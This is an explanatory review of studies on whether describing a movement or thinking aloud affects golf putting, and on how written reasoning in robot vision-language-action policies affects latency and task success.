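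Lewis and Dawkins suspected that their golfers hadn't written enough. Some had stopped after a minute and sat quietly for the other four, whereas Flegal and Anderson's golfers had produced about 140 words each. For the second experiment, they had 16 regular golfers and 16 novices describe a putt aloud, and prompted anyone who fell silent with remarks such as "tell me more about the grip". They also added a task in which people described a stranger's face. This time everyone took five putts after each task, and the researchers measured how far each ball stopped from a target.

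The golfers putted worse after describing a putt than after reading the newspaper. The data were about five times more likely if describing a putt has an effect than if it has none. They also putted worse after describing the face, and worse after naming small letters than after naming large ones. None of the tasks noticeably affected the novices.

This supports Flegal and Anderson's result but undermines the simplest reading of it. The golfers named letters aloud in both letter tasks, so speaking can't explain why only the small letters hurt their putting. Describing a stranger's nose also doesn't involve thinking about golf. Lewis and Dawkins propose that examining something detail by detail puts people in an analytic frame of mind, which they carry over to the next thing they do. If they are right, describing a putt does harm because it involves prolonged analysis, and it may hardly matter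 that the description is about putting, or even that it is in words.

This is limited evidence, though, because the second experiment had 16 golfers who took five putts after each task, and the difference between golfers and novices only just reached statistical significance. Lewis and Dawkins had also changed the putting task, the measure and the way people gave their descriptions after the first experiment failed. These changes were sensible, but making them all at once makes it hard to know which one mattered.

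### Does describing help beginners?

Many coaches assume that beginners learn faster if they put a new movement into words, and French rules for physical education expect high-school students to acquire such verbal knowledge. Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues (2012) tested the assumption in *Novice motor performance* on 80 people who had never played golf. Half learned to putt from close to the hole, starting at 25 cm and moving back to 100 cm, and rarely missed. The other half started at 225 cm and moved in to 150 cm, and missed about half the time.

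The two kinds of training were meant to produce different kinds of knowledge. People who keep missing test theories about what they are doing wrong and so build up rules they can state, while people who rarely miss have less reason to do this. After 160 putts, half of each group spent three minutes writing down everything they had attended to, and the other half did word puzzles. Everyone then took 40 putts from 125 cm.

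Among the people who had rarely missed, those who wrote a description sank 27.8 putts on average and those who did puzzles sank 28.9, which is not a reliable difference. If describing a skill mainly harmed knowledge that is hard to put into words, this group should have suffered most. Among the people who had often missed, the describers improved less than those who did puzzles, from 26.3 putts at 150 cm to 28.8 at 125 cm, compared with 24.8 to 30.5. Chauvel and colleagues concluded that describing a movement distorts the rules people have learned but leaves their nonverbal skill intact.

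The data give little support for that. The describers improved less partly because they happened to be ahead before they described anything, and on the final test they were only 1.7 putts out of 40 behind. Chauvel and colleagues also compared each person's final score with a prediction from that person's earlier putts. By this measure the describers did worse overall, but a gap that large would turn up about 7% of the time if describing had no effect. The effect of describing did not differ reliably between the two kinds of training. Overall, there is no sign that describing helped beginners and only weak evidence that it hurt them.

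*Efficacy of Verbally Describing One's Own Body Movement in Motor Skill Acquisition* (Kawasaki, Kono and Tozawa, 2019) found that describing the movement clearly helped with a different skill. Thirty-six beginners practised rotating two wooden balls in the left hand. Half then spent two minutes explaining aloud how to do it well, while the rest read a science magazine aloud. Those who explained went from 11.5 rotations a minute to 15.9 immediately afterwards and 21.0 the next day. The magazine readers went from 12.7 to 13.2 and then 14.7.

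The two studies may have had different results because they asked people to describe different things. Kawasaki's participants had to state tips for succeeding, which encourages people to pick out something useful and try it. Chauvel's had to recall everything they had attended to over 160 putts, useful or not. This is only a guess, because the studies also differed in the skill involved, the length of the descriptions, and whether people spoke or wrote.

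### Reporting thoughts and explaining them

People can also talk about a task without describing their movements. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who developed thinking aloud as a research method, distinguished between reporting thoughts and explaining them. A golfer who mutters "this one's longer" is reporting a thought they already had. Explaining why the last putt drifted left, or describing the stroke to somebody else, requires thoughts the golfer might not otherwise have had. Ericsson (2002) used this distinction to discuss verbal overshadowing. Standard think-aloud instructions let people say whatever is on their minds, whereas describing a face for five minutes forces them to keep finding more to say.

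A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best compared people who talked during a task with people who did the same task silently. People who only reported their thoughts did as well as the silent ones, and people who explained their thoughts did better. However, most of the tasks were mental. Whitehead, Taylor and Polman (2015) wrote in *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes* that they knew of no earlier study that had tested whether thinking aloud affects movement. So the meta-analysis is little evidence that thinking aloud is harmless in golf. Explaining a step in a logic problem may expose a mistake, but there is no obvious reason why explaining a putt should improve it.

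Thinking aloud can harm performance even on mental tasks. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested four tasks and found that thinking aloud changed people's accuracy in two of them, simple addition and choosing between gambles. It also generally slowed people down.

### Golfers who think aloud

Whitehead and colleagues tested 30 skilled golfers, whose average handicap was about 5, and 30 novices. Everyone took 30 putts from three metres. A third of each group reported their thoughts, a third also explained them, and a third putted silently. Those who spoke did so before and after each putt but not during the stroke. The table gives the average number of putts they sank.

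| Golfers | Silent | Reporting thoughts | Explaining thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 9.4 | 12.3 | 11.2 |
| Novice | 3.7 | 6.6 | 7.3 |

The golfers who talked sank more putts than the silent ones, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The results show no sign of harm, though with ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

What the golfers talked about may explain why. Whitehead and colleagues found that, over 30 putts, skilled golfers who explained their thoughts made about 15 remarks about planning and 16 about how a putt had gone, but fewer than three about technique. Novices who explained theirs made about nine remarks about technique. The skilled golfers also averaged only about 13 words per putt, even when explaining. They didn't have to describe their grip and stance for five minutes, so their results don't conflict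 with Flegal and Anderson's.

In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson let golfers talk until the putter hit the ball. The 52 golfers were in two groups, a stronger one with an average handicap of about 4 and a weaker one with an average of 23. Each golfer took 40 putts, some from one metre and some from two, and thought aloud on four-fifths of them. They sank about the same proportion of putts when talking as when silent, but took 22.4 seconds per putt instead of 17.9.

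The stronger golfers reported more thoughts per putt than the weaker ones, about 6 compared with 4. They also reported more when the putt was long or from a new spot. Much of the difference between the groups came from thoughts about strategy, such as how far the putt was and how hard to hit it. Both groups averaged only about one thought per putt about the mechanics of the stroke. In another study, Whitehead, Taylor and Polman had six stronger and six weaker players think aloud over six holes of a real course, and again the stronger players' thoughts were more about planning.

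Arsal and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that experts putt on autopilot. It shows that good golfers think a lot before a putt, but it is weaker evidence about the stroke itself, which takes about a second and leaves little time to talk. Their comparison of talking with silence is also limited because the same golfers did both, with the silent putts scattered among the spoken ones. If talking has a lingering effect, as Flegal and Anderson claim, it would have spoiled the silent putts too, and the comparison would show no difference. Whitehead's experiment doesn't have this problem, because its silent golfers never thought aloud.

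Arsal and colleagues' stronger point is that instructions shape what people say. In 2001, Beilock and Carr asked expert golfers to describe their last putt in enough detail for a friend to copy it. The experts listed an average of 3.6 mechanical steps, such as taking the putter back and swinging through the ball. An observer could have written much of this list without knowing what the golfers were thinking. Arsal's more skilled golfers, who were free to say whatever came to mind, mentioned an average of only 1.1 mechanical steps.

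The same doubt applies to anything people write after a movement. Whitehead and colleagues had six golfers explain their thoughts during play, then interviewed them about the same holes between ten minutes and two days later. Only about 40% of the themes matched, even in the earliest interviews. The interviewers' questions must account for some of the mismatch, but Russo and colleagues also found that people who reported their thoughts after a task forgot or invented a good deal. Flegal and Anderson's golfers may have written down what they knew about putting in general, rather than what they remembered of the putts they had just made.

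### Which words do harm, and to whom

The evidence of harm comes from a narrow situation, in which reasonably good amateur golfers describe a putt in detail for five minutes and then putt immediately. Flegal and Anderson found that this made putting worse. Lewis and Dawkins found the same when they kept golfers talking for the full time, but not when golfers could stop early. Describing a face did similar harm, so there is no good evidence that describing the movement is worse than other kinds of detailed analysis.

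The harm may not last long. Flegal and Anderson suggest that describing a skill could affect long-term memory, but they tested their golfers only once, right after the writing. In research on faces, the effect of naming small letters wore off after people had looked at about five faces. If golf is similar, golfers might recover after a few putts.

Short remarks about plans and results, made between strokes, have not harmed golfers at any level that researchers have tested. These results don't establish that talking about the slope of the green is safer than talking about the wrists, because the think-aloud studies mostly tested golfers who were either better or worse than the ones Flegal and Anderson found vulnerable. None of these studies compared five minutes of talk about strategy with five minutes of talk about the stroke in the same kind of golfer.

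The most consistent drawback of talking during a task is that it slows people down. Arsal's golfers took about a quarter longer over each putt, which did them no harm because the ball was stationary. The drivers in Young and colleagues' experiment, who commented on the road as they watched it, were slower to react to hazards.

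## How does a robot come to write before it acts, and how much time does that take?

The golfers who thought aloud had all learned to talk long before they could putt, but a robot policy has to learn its words along with its movements, and the usual training recordings contain few words. Zawalski and colleagues started from BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 demonstrations in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. Each recording has camera images, the arm's positions and a short instruction, but no explanation of why the operator moved the arm that way.

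### Writing the reasons afterwards

The collection contains more than 2.5 million individual steps, too many for people to annotate by hand. Zawalski and colleagues had other AI models write the missing text, in five stages:

1. A vision-language model called Prismatic describes the scene in the camera image.
2. An object detector, Grounding DINO, takes the instruction and the description and draws a box around each object they mention.
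3. A program checks which way the arm went over the next four time steps and picks a matching phrase, such as "move left", from a list of 729.
4. Two more vision models locate the gripper in the image.
5. Google's Gemini receives the instruction, the description and the list of movements. It writes a plan for the whole task and, for every step, the current subtask and a brief reason for the movement.

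Labelling the whole collection took seven days.

Gemini is given a movement that a person has already made and writes a reason for it. The policy then learns to write this kind of text before it acts. The text is more like what Flegal and Anderson's golfers wrote about their finished putts than like thinking aloud. The operator may have moved left for a different reason from the one Gemini wrote. The text can still help a policy if it points to the right objects, but nothing in this procedure ensures that it will describe how the policy arrives at a movement.

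For training, the researchers place the text between the observation and the recorded action. The network, OpenVLA, practises predicting each token from everything that comes before it. If the text r consists of the tokens r₁ to r_N, the policy learns

p(r, A | o) = p(r₁ | o) · p(r₂ | o, r₁) · … · p(r_N | o, r₁, …, r_N₋₁) · p(A | o, r).

The last factor is the movement, which OpenVLA also produces as tokens.

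Asking a robot policy to think step by step doesn't work well, though it often gets a chatbot to reason, because the language models inside robot policies are relatively small. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, likewise write that prompting alone usually can't produce this kind of reasoning. But once a policy has been trained on reasoning text for one robot, a prompt can get it to write reasoning for others. Zawalski and colleagues trained one policy on recordings from many robots, with reasoning text for only one type of arm. When they started its output with "TASK:", it also wrote plausible reasoning for the other robots.

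### One pass of the network for every token

Because each token depends on the ones before it, the policy has to run its network once for every token it writes. Writing N tokens therefore takes roughly N × t, where t is the time for one pass. Reading is much quicker because the network can process all the tokens of an existing text together.

In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured t for 18 open policies on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer that a robot can carry. A pass took between 20 and 52 milliseconds, depending on the policy. In DeepThinkVLA, the policy that writes a paragraph before turning on the stove, reasoning took about 91% of the time between observation and action.

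At these speeds, a policy has time to write very little. The robot arm in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, carries out 20 actions a second, so DeepThinkVLA's chunk of ten actions lasts 500 milliseconds. At 20 to 52 milliseconds per token, a policy could write about 10 to 25 tokens in that time, or one sentence at most, even if it needed no time to process the image or compute the movement.

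Choosing a smaller network is an unreliable way to reduce latency, since the number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation in latency on the Jetson. The slowest policy, VLA-0, wrote no reasoning but took 6.3 seconds because it writes its movements as decimal numbers, which takes 208 tokens. The fastest, X-VLA, took 77 milliseconds because its action expert refines a whole chunk of actions in a few steps. The delay comes from generating output token by token, whether that output is written reasoning or movements.

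### One example in milliseconds

*TacitVLA* has the cleanest timings because it compares the same architecture trained with and without written reasoning, running both versions on the same processor, an NVIDIA H100. The paper divides the time into three parts. T_action is the time the policy needs to process the images and instruction and compute the movement. T_reason is the time it needs to write the text and take it into account. T_exec, the execution window, is the time the robot spends carrying out its current actions before the next ones are due. The latency is T_action without text and T_action + T_reason with it.

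On LIBERO, the text is a short paragraph, typically like one 46-word training example that gives the positions of the stove, its knob and a moka pot, and ends with the conclusion that the stove has to come first. The policy that wrote no text took 147 milliseconds to produce its next actions. The one that wrote text took 149 milliseconds for the action path and 345 for the text, or 495 in total after rounding. The robot carries out five actions per call at 20 a second, so it has 250 milliseconds to prepare the next ones. They are ready 103 milliseconds early without text and 245 milliseconds late with it.

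The same researchers timed other tasks, with different lengths of text and different windows. All times are in milliseconds, on one H100.

| Task | What the policy writes | Latency without text | Latency with text | Execution window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | a short paragraph | 147 | 495 | 250 |
| Simulated driving | about a sentence | 127 | 269 | 100 |
| Counting tasks | the next subtask | 127 | 220 | 800 |

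On the counting tasks, where the robot has to keep track of how many times it has done something, the policy can write its text with more than half a second to spare. The driving policy misses its time window even when it writes nothing. Writing makes a robot late only if the text is long compared with the time left over, which depends on the task.

The length of the window is also partly a choice. On LIBERO, the policy computes ten actions and the robot discards the last five. If the robot carried out all ten, the window would be 500 milliseconds, just long enough for the paragraph, but the arm would move for half a second at a time without a new image.

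### From half a second to eight seconds

Other researchers have measured much longer delays, mostly with policies like the one Zawalski and colleagues built, which write around 350 tokens for each action. Chen and colleagues report that such a policy produces 1 to 1.2 actions per second, compared with 3 to 4 for the same architecture without text. This comparison understates the slowdown because the writing policy ran on an H100, a data-centre processor, with software compiled to use fast 8-bit arithmetic, while the other ran uncompiled on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers. When the writing policy also ran uncompiled on a 4090, it produced only 0.3 to 0.5 actions per second, so writing made it roughly 6 to 13 times slower.

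*VisualThink-VLA* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap. On BridgeData V2, a policy with written reasoning took 8.377 seconds per step, about 24 times as long as plain OpenVLA, which took 0.345 seconds with neither text nor extra information. The paper's own method took 0.367 seconds. It gives OpenVLA extra information extracted from the images, such as the locations and edges of objects. The paper does not name the processor used.

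*Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports just under five seconds per step for a policy that writes before acting, running on an RTX 4090. The table converts all of these results into seconds per step.

| Measured by | Hardware | With text | Without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TacitVLA*, on LIBERO | H100 for both | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Chen and colleagues | H100, compiled, with text; RTX 4090 without | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
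| Chen and colleagues | RTX 4090 for both, uncompiled | 2.0 to 3.3 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| Duan and colleagues | RTX 4090 | 5.0 | not measured |
| Gao and colleagues | not named | 8.4 | 0.35 |

The times with text differ by a factor of 17, so a single figure such as "eight seconds" is a poor guide to written reasoning in general. Much of the difference comes from the length of the text, the processor and the software. If the policy in the last row wrote 350 tokens, it took about 24 milliseconds per token, which is in line with Xu's measurements. The step in the first row also produces five usable actions, whereas policies of Zawalski's type produce only one per step.

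Delays will probably keep shrinking. Xu and colleagues made the policy π0.5 run 7.2 times faster on the Jetson just by changing the software and the arithmetic precision. But the fastest software they tried supported only two of their 18 policies, and neither wrote reasoning in their tests.

### Stop and wait, or act on an old image

A robot can stand still while it computes its next actions. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this synchronous inference in *VLASH* and describe it as the usual arrangement. With the LIBERO timings, each cycle of computing and moving would take 147 + 250 = 397 milliseconds without text and 495 + 250 = 745 milliseconds with it. With text, the arm would take almost twice as long to make the same movements and would stand still for two-thirds of that time.

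A robot that waits is also slow to respond to changes, because it takes no new images while it moves. Suppose someone nudges a cup just after the camera has taken an image. The writing policy takes 495 milliseconds to compute actions for the cup's old position, and the arm takes 250 milliseconds to carry them out. The policy then gets a new image and needs another 495 milliseconds to compute new actions. The arm therefore starts responding to the nudge 1.24 seconds after it happens. If the policy wrote no text, the delay would be 0.54 seconds.

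Such slow reactions do the most harm when something else in the scene keeps moving. Tang and colleagues had a robot arm play whack-a-mole and table tennis with a person, and it failed at both when it had to stop and wait. The arm used π0.5 without written reasoning, so the ordinary delay of a large network was already too long. A policy that also wrote a paragraph before each stroke would do worse.

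In the other option, asynchronous inference, the robot keeps moving while the policy computes the next actions. If the policy takes an image at time t and needs Δ time steps to respond, its plan starts at t, but the robot starts carrying it out at t + Δ. By then the arm and the objects may have moved, so a plan that was right for the image can make the arm jerk or miss.

Tang and colleagues found a way to fix half of this problem. The robot's movements during the delay are already set, so it can add them up to calculate where its arm will be when the new actions begin. They train the policy to plan from that future position. This cut reaction times by a factor of up to 11.8 compared with stopping and waiting, and let the arm keep up table-tennis rallies. Zewe (2026) reports in *Making robots faster by helping them think ahead* that the method also doubled the speed of tasks such as picking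 up and placing objects. Some of that gain came from merging groups of small movements into single larger ones, which is separate from how the robot handles the delay.

The method can't predict where the ball or the cup will be, so it works best when the delay is short. Tang and colleagues tested delays of up to three time steps in LIBERO. A policy that writes a paragraph first needs 495 milliseconds, or about ten steps, to produce its next actions. The robot would finish its five current actions halfway through that time, so it would still have to carry out longer chunks or pause.

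These delays are easy to overlook because the standard LIBERO test pauses the simulation while the policy computes. A policy could spend a minute writing each paragraph without lowering its success rate, so Tang and colleagues had to add the delays themselves.

### Reusing what the robot has already written

Much of what these policies write repeats what they wrote at the previous step. Duan and colleagues compared the reasoning at successive steps in 1,110 recordings from BridgeData V2 and found that 91.6% of the plan stayed the same. A robot carrying a carrot to a bowl doesn't need to work out that plan again at each step.

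Zawalski and colleagues used this in 2024. They kept the plan and other high-level text fixed for five steps at a time, which made the policy 24% faster. They also tried running two copies of the policy at once, with one updating the high-level text while the other used the latest text to choose movements. This made the policy 40% faster but took twice the computing power.

Duan and colleagues went further with Fast ECoT, which needs no new training. Normally the policy writes the plan, then the subtask, then the movement, and so on, finishing each part before it starts the next. For each part, Fast ECoT replaces the parts that would come before it with their text from the *previous* step, so the policy can write all the parts at the same time. In the asynchronous version, the robot also acts as soon as its movement is ready, while the policy writes the rest of the text in the background.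 The table shows the average latency in milliseconds on an RTX 4090.

| Version | LIBERO | Real robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one part after another | 4,997 | 5,556 |
| Original, with lower-precision arithmetic | 2,180 | 2,437 |
| Fast ECoT, all parts at once | 2,156 | 2,479 |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 686 | 716 |

Writing all the parts at once more than halved the delay, but so did storing the original network's numbers at lower precision. The asynchronous version, which doesn't wait for the text, reduced the delay most. On LIBERO, both versions of Fast ECoT completed more tasks than the original. On the real arm, the asynchronous version completed more than the original, and the other version completed about as many. The asynchronous version is still about twice as slow as the policies without text that Chen and colleagues timed on the same type of card. Its latency also varies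 widely, with a standard deviation of 412 milliseconds on LIBERO, so an engineer who has to guarantee a response time would need to plan for the slow steps.

An asynchronous robot also acts on text about an earlier image. The plan rarely changes, so an old plan does little harm, but an old description of where the objects are could send the arm to the wrong place. On the LIBERO tasks with the most varied object layouts, the asynchronous version did worse than the version that waits, and Duan and colleagues suspect that outdated descriptions are the reason. With 100 attempts for each version, the difference could also be chance. They acknowledge that reusing text helps less when the reasoning changes quickly from step to step. That is likely to happen when the scene is changing quickly, which is also when acting late does the most harm.

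## Do robots succeed more or less often when they write before acting?

The first results suggested that robots succeed more often when they write before acting, which might make up for their being slower. Zawalski and colleagues reported in 2024 that training OpenVLA to write before acting raised its success rate by 28 percentage points on tasks that differed from its training demonstrations. The original and retrained versions learned from the same demonstrations, but only the retrained one also learned from text.

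Robot policies have improved a great deal since then, so the size of that gap is a poor guide to current ones. The gap also doesn't show whether the robots did better because they wrote before acting or because they had learned to write.

### Gains on tasks with many steps

In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team tested a single policy with its written reasoning on and off, alternating between the two on the same robots so that any change in the surroundings would affect both. While a humanoid robot packs a bag, for example, the policy writes that the next step is to pick up the tennis ball with the left hand, and adds how the arm and wrist should move. On tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour, the robots got considerably further with the reasoning on. In one run, a water bottle slipped out of the robot's right hand and landed near its left,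 and the policy then wrote that the next step was to pick it up with the left hand.

This comparison may overstate the benefit of writing, because a policy that has learned to act on its own text may do worse without it than a policy that never had any text.

The policy also didn't plan very well. On a set of longer tasks, some of which required a web search, it made at most 44% of the possible progress on its own. When a separate model planned and gave it one step at a time, progress was often close to 80%. The planner had to be good, though, because planning failures rose from 9% to 25.5% when an ordinary chatbot model did the planning. So plans in words can help a robot a lot even if the network that moves the arm doesn't write them.

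In *Thinking VLA*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a longer chain of reasoning matter. Their policy writes what should happen next, generates an image of how the scene should then look, writes a second text about how to get there, and then produces the movement. They removed parts of this chain and had a two-armed robot attempt five tasks, 20 times each. The table gives success rates in percent. The long tasks were making breakfast and assembling an equation.

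| Version | Hanging a cup | Two long tasks | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Without the first text | 90 | 67.5 | 79 |
| Without the second text | 90 | 52.5 | 70 |
| Image only | 90 | 45 | 67 |
| Short text naming the subtask only | 90 | 47.5 | 69 |

Removing text made no difference to success at hanging a cup, which takes one step, but lowered success a lot on the long tasks. The second text, about how to make the movement, seems to have helped more than the first. With 100 attempts per version, the six-point drop from removing the first text could easily be chance, but the 15-point drop from removing the second probably isn't.

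A robot without a chain of reasoning can do better than these reduced versions did. Lu and colleagues also tested π0.5, whose design they built their policy on, and it completed 70% of the long tasks, more than any of the reduced versions. The policy with the full chain beat π0.5 by only ten points, or four attempts out of 40. The two policies were also trained differently, so even that small gain may not come from the reasoning.

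In simulation, Lu and colleagues compared their reasoning policy with X-VLA, which had the shortest delay in Xu's measurements. On the easier setting of 20 two-armed tasks, the reasoning policy succeeded 77.9% of the time and X-VLA 69.2%. On the harder setting, X-VLA succeeded more often, 35.4% to 29.3%. That lead came entirely from the shortest tasks, where X-VLA succeeded 49.7% of the time and the reasoning policy 33.4%. On longer tasks, the reasoning policy did better in both settings. The two policies differ in many ways, but this pattern fits the other results, in which reasoning helps most when a task has several steps.

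### When text made DeepThinkVLA better and when it made it worse

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepThinkVLA* that written reasoning can also lower a robot's success rate. They argue that it helps only if the policy produces text and movements in different ways and also learns from whether its attempts succeed, in addition to imitating examples.

The first condition is about how the network produces its output. Each word depends on the words before it, but the parts of a movement, such as how far the gripper moves and how much it turns, happen together. DeepThinkVLA writes its text one token at a time, then produces all 70 numbers of an action chunk at once, seven for each of ten movements. Its predecessor, π0-FAST, produces everything one token at a time.

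Yin and colleagues trained both kinds of policy with and without text. The table shows their average success rates on the four standard LIBERO suites, each with ten tasks. All four policies learned by imitation only.

| How the policy produces movements | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 85.5% | 81.3% |
| All at once | 92.7% | 96.8% |

Writing text before acting lowered the first policy's success rate by 4.2 points and raised the second's by 4.1. Most of the first policy's loss came from one suite, Goal, in which the objects and their layout stay the same and only the instruction changes. Its success there fell from 88.6% to 74.6%. On the suite with the longest tasks, the same policy did slightly better with text than without. The average over the four suites therefore understates the harm on Goal.

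The way of producing movements explains only part of the difference between 81.3% and 96.8%, though the paper attributes all of it to that. In the table, producing movements all at once gained 7.2 points even without text. The rest of the difference depends on how well each method works with text.

The first condition can't be a general rule either, because the policies that Zawalski et al. and Chen et al. trained also produce text and movements one token at a time, and they did much better with text. Something more specific to π0-FAST may explain its loss, such as the compressed code in which it writes movements, but nobody has tested this.

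The second condition concerns training, because a policy that only imitates examples may learn to write text in the right style without using it. Yin and colleagues therefore let DeepThinkVLA practise in simulation and rewarded it for completing tasks. They also gave a small reward for formatting the text correctly, but none for its content. This practice raised the success rate from 52.5% to 59.3% on a harder set of simulated two-armed tasks.

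Their main evidence for the second condition comes from a test in which they changed the simulated arm's joint limits, so the robot had to reach the same goals with different movements. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Normal arm | Changed joint limits | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, without text | 85.5 | 53.9 | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | 96.8 | 64.8 | 32.0 |
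| DeepThinkVLA, after practice | 97.0 | 72.6 | 24.4 |

DeepThinkVLA's text seems to have been about as useful before the practice as after it. When the researchers blanked out the text in the test with the changed limits, success fell by 4.3 points before the practice and by 3.8 after it. Yin and colleagues call the text that the policy learned by imitation "fake reasoning" because the first two policies lost about the same number of points, but equal losses don't show this. With the changed limits, the imitating policy still succeeded 10.9 points more often than π0-FAST, and the two also differ in how they produce movements.

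Practice made DeepThinkVLA more robust, but it might have done the same for a policy without text. Yin and colleagues trained such a policy with the same rewards, and it reached 93.8% on the normal LIBERO tasks, but the joint-limit results don't include it. On the normal tasks, text was associated with a gain of 4.1 points before practice and 3.2 after, so the gain there didn't require the second condition.

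The text that helped was mostly simple. Yin and colleagues checked 1,000 texts that the finished policy had written. Nearly all named an object, a position and an action, but only 38% explicitly connected the goal or the state of the scene to the next step. Most were closer to "the bowl is on the left, pick up the bowl" than to a comparison of alternatives.

### Does the gain come from writing or from learning to write?

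Chen and colleagues set out to explain why written reasoning helps. They considered three hypotheses:

- Learning to write the text makes the network represent useful things, such as where the objects are. If so, the policy should keep most of the benefit when it stops writing.
- The text makes movements easier to learn. A policy can first learn how "move left" corresponds to a motor command, and only later learn to get from an image to that command. If so, it should be enough to show the policy the text during training, without teaching it to write any.
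- Extra tokens give the network more computation before it acts. If so, meaningless tokens should help as well.

They trained several policies for the first idea and one for each of the others. They tested all of them on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and on two harder versions, one with objects in new positions and one with additional objects. They then tested the best policies on a real robot arm, with tasks similar to those in BridgeData V2. The table gives success rates in percent.

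| What the policy learned from | Writes when deployed | LIBERO-90 | Average of all three versions | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movements only | no | 82.0 | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| Text before every movement | yes | 90.8 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Text before some movements, none before others | no | 89.4 | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Text first, movements in a later stage | no | 87.1 | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Text and movements in separate examples, mixed together | no | 84.2 | 69.3 | not tested |
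| Text to read but not to write | no | 84.1 | 70.3 | not tested |
| 200 meaningless tokens before every movement | meaningless tokens | 79.8 | 63.7 | not tested |

On the simulated tasks, nearly all of the gain came from training with text. The policy trained with text before some of its movements did as well without writing as the policy that always wrote, and it did no better when the researchers turned its writing on. Each average covers 13,500 attempts, so these comparisons are precise.

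Meaningless tokens made the policy about 3.8 points worse on average across the versions with 100, 200 and 300 tokens. This is evidence against the idea that extra computation alone helps robots, at least for the small network in this test, which had about a billion parameters.

Learning from text first and movements afterwards improved the policy by 5.4 points over learning from movements alone, while mixing the two kinds of examples added only 1.9. Chen and colleagues suspect that a network that learns both at once, in separate examples, uses different parameters for each, so its movements don't benefit from what it learns about objects. They didn't look inside the networks to check this explanation.

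On the real arm, the policy that wrote before acting succeeded most often. It beat the policy with text before some movements by 17 points, which is unlikely to be chance. It beat the policy that had learned text first by only 8 points, which could be chance with about 111 attempts per policy. Learning text first raised success by about 19 points over learning movements only, so even here, training may account for most of the gain.

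When the policy trained with text before some movements wrote nothing, it mainly failed by picking up the wrong object or bumping into something. Writing seems well suited to preventing both errors, since the text includes a box around each object and a reason for each movement. On tasks with a target on a raised surface, the policy that wrote succeeded 58% of the time, while the policies that didn't write succeeded at most 33% of the time. But when the robot had to put a mushroom or a carrot to the left or right of the other, the policy that wrote succeeded 75% of the time, while both policies that had learned from text but wrote none succeeded every time. Each figure comes from a handful of attempts.

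Chen and colleagues suggest that writing made no difference in LIBERO-90 because its tasks are so repetitive. The right plan and object labels hardly change from one attempt to the next, so a policy can memorize them. The real tasks included objects that were not in the training recordings, and for those the policy could not rely on memorization alone.

### Hiding the text from the part that moves

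The policies in Chen's comparison differ in their training data and the order in which they were trained on it. *TacitVLA* describes a cleaner test. The researchers took a policy in which a separate action expert produces the movements, and trained two versions of it with the same data, text and settings. In one, the action expert had access to the text that the backbone had just generated. In the other, they blocked that access, leaving only the images, the instruction and other inputs. A third version, No Reasoning, was trained without reasoning text.

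If the visible text helps only because learning to write it improves the backbone, the first two versions should do equally well. On LIBERO and in driving, the version with hidden text doesn't need to write any text when deployed, since nothing would use it.

The table gives the main results. LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 variations on LIBERO tasks that change the camera, lighting, starting position and so on. The driving score, also in percent, measures how well the policy drove a simulated car through 441 traffic scenes.

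| Test | No Reasoning | Visible text | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| Simulated driving | 46.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 |

Learning to write improved success by five to six points on LIBERO-Plus and in driving. Letting the action expert read the text added almost nothing. Neither made a difference on standard LIBERO, where all three versions nearly always succeed.

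This could happen because the backbone writes the text from the images, the instruction and its other inputs, all of which the action expert can already access. The action expert could therefore work out anything in the text without reading it. At most, reading the text saves it some work, and it saves little when a well-trained backbone already represents the important facts.

This doesn't contradict Chen's results on the real arm. In a kitchen full of unfamiliar objects, the backbone may fail to identify the screwdriver on its own, and writing down the answer may help. *TacitVLA* used only simulated robot tasks, and most variations in LIBERO-Plus change how a familiar task looks rather than what the robot has to find.

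The near-tie on LIBERO-Plus also hides two large differences. The table shows success rates in percent for three of the seven kinds of variation.

| What changed | No Reasoning | Visible text | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm's starting position | 59.7 | 71.1 | 69.9 |
| The camera's position | 41.0 | 51.5 | 42.2 |
| Noise in the images | 51.7 | 51.1 | 60.0 |

When the camera had moved, the policy gained about ten points if the action expert could read the text and almost nothing if it couldn't. With noisy images, learning to write added about eight points, but only if the action expert couldn't see the text. Perhaps the backbone misread the noisy images and wrote something false, which misled the action expert. The researchers don't report whether the text was wrong more often with noisy images.

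Each of these figures comes from about 1,600 cases, repeated three times, so luck during testing can't explain gaps of nine points. Luck during training might, because the researchers trained each version only once, and two training runs with identical settings can produce policies with different strengths. Training settings can also matter a lot. On a set of counting tasks in the same paper, the version with visible text succeeded between 73.0% and 86.7% of the time, depending on how much weight training gave to the backbone's text and action tokens.

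### Text as a memory

Text can give a robot a record of what has already happened, which images can't. In a simulated task called Press Button, the robot sees two numbers and has to press one button as many times as the first number and another button as many times as the second. The scene looks the same after three presses as after two, so a policy given only the current image and a few earlier ones can't determine how many presses are left.

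In *TacitVLA*, the policies with text read a ledger of their past steps before each new action chunk. They completed the Press Button task about 74% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the No Reasoning policy, which had no ledger. On three other memory tasks in the same set, all three versions scored within a point of each other, so almost all of the advantage of text came from counting in Press Button.

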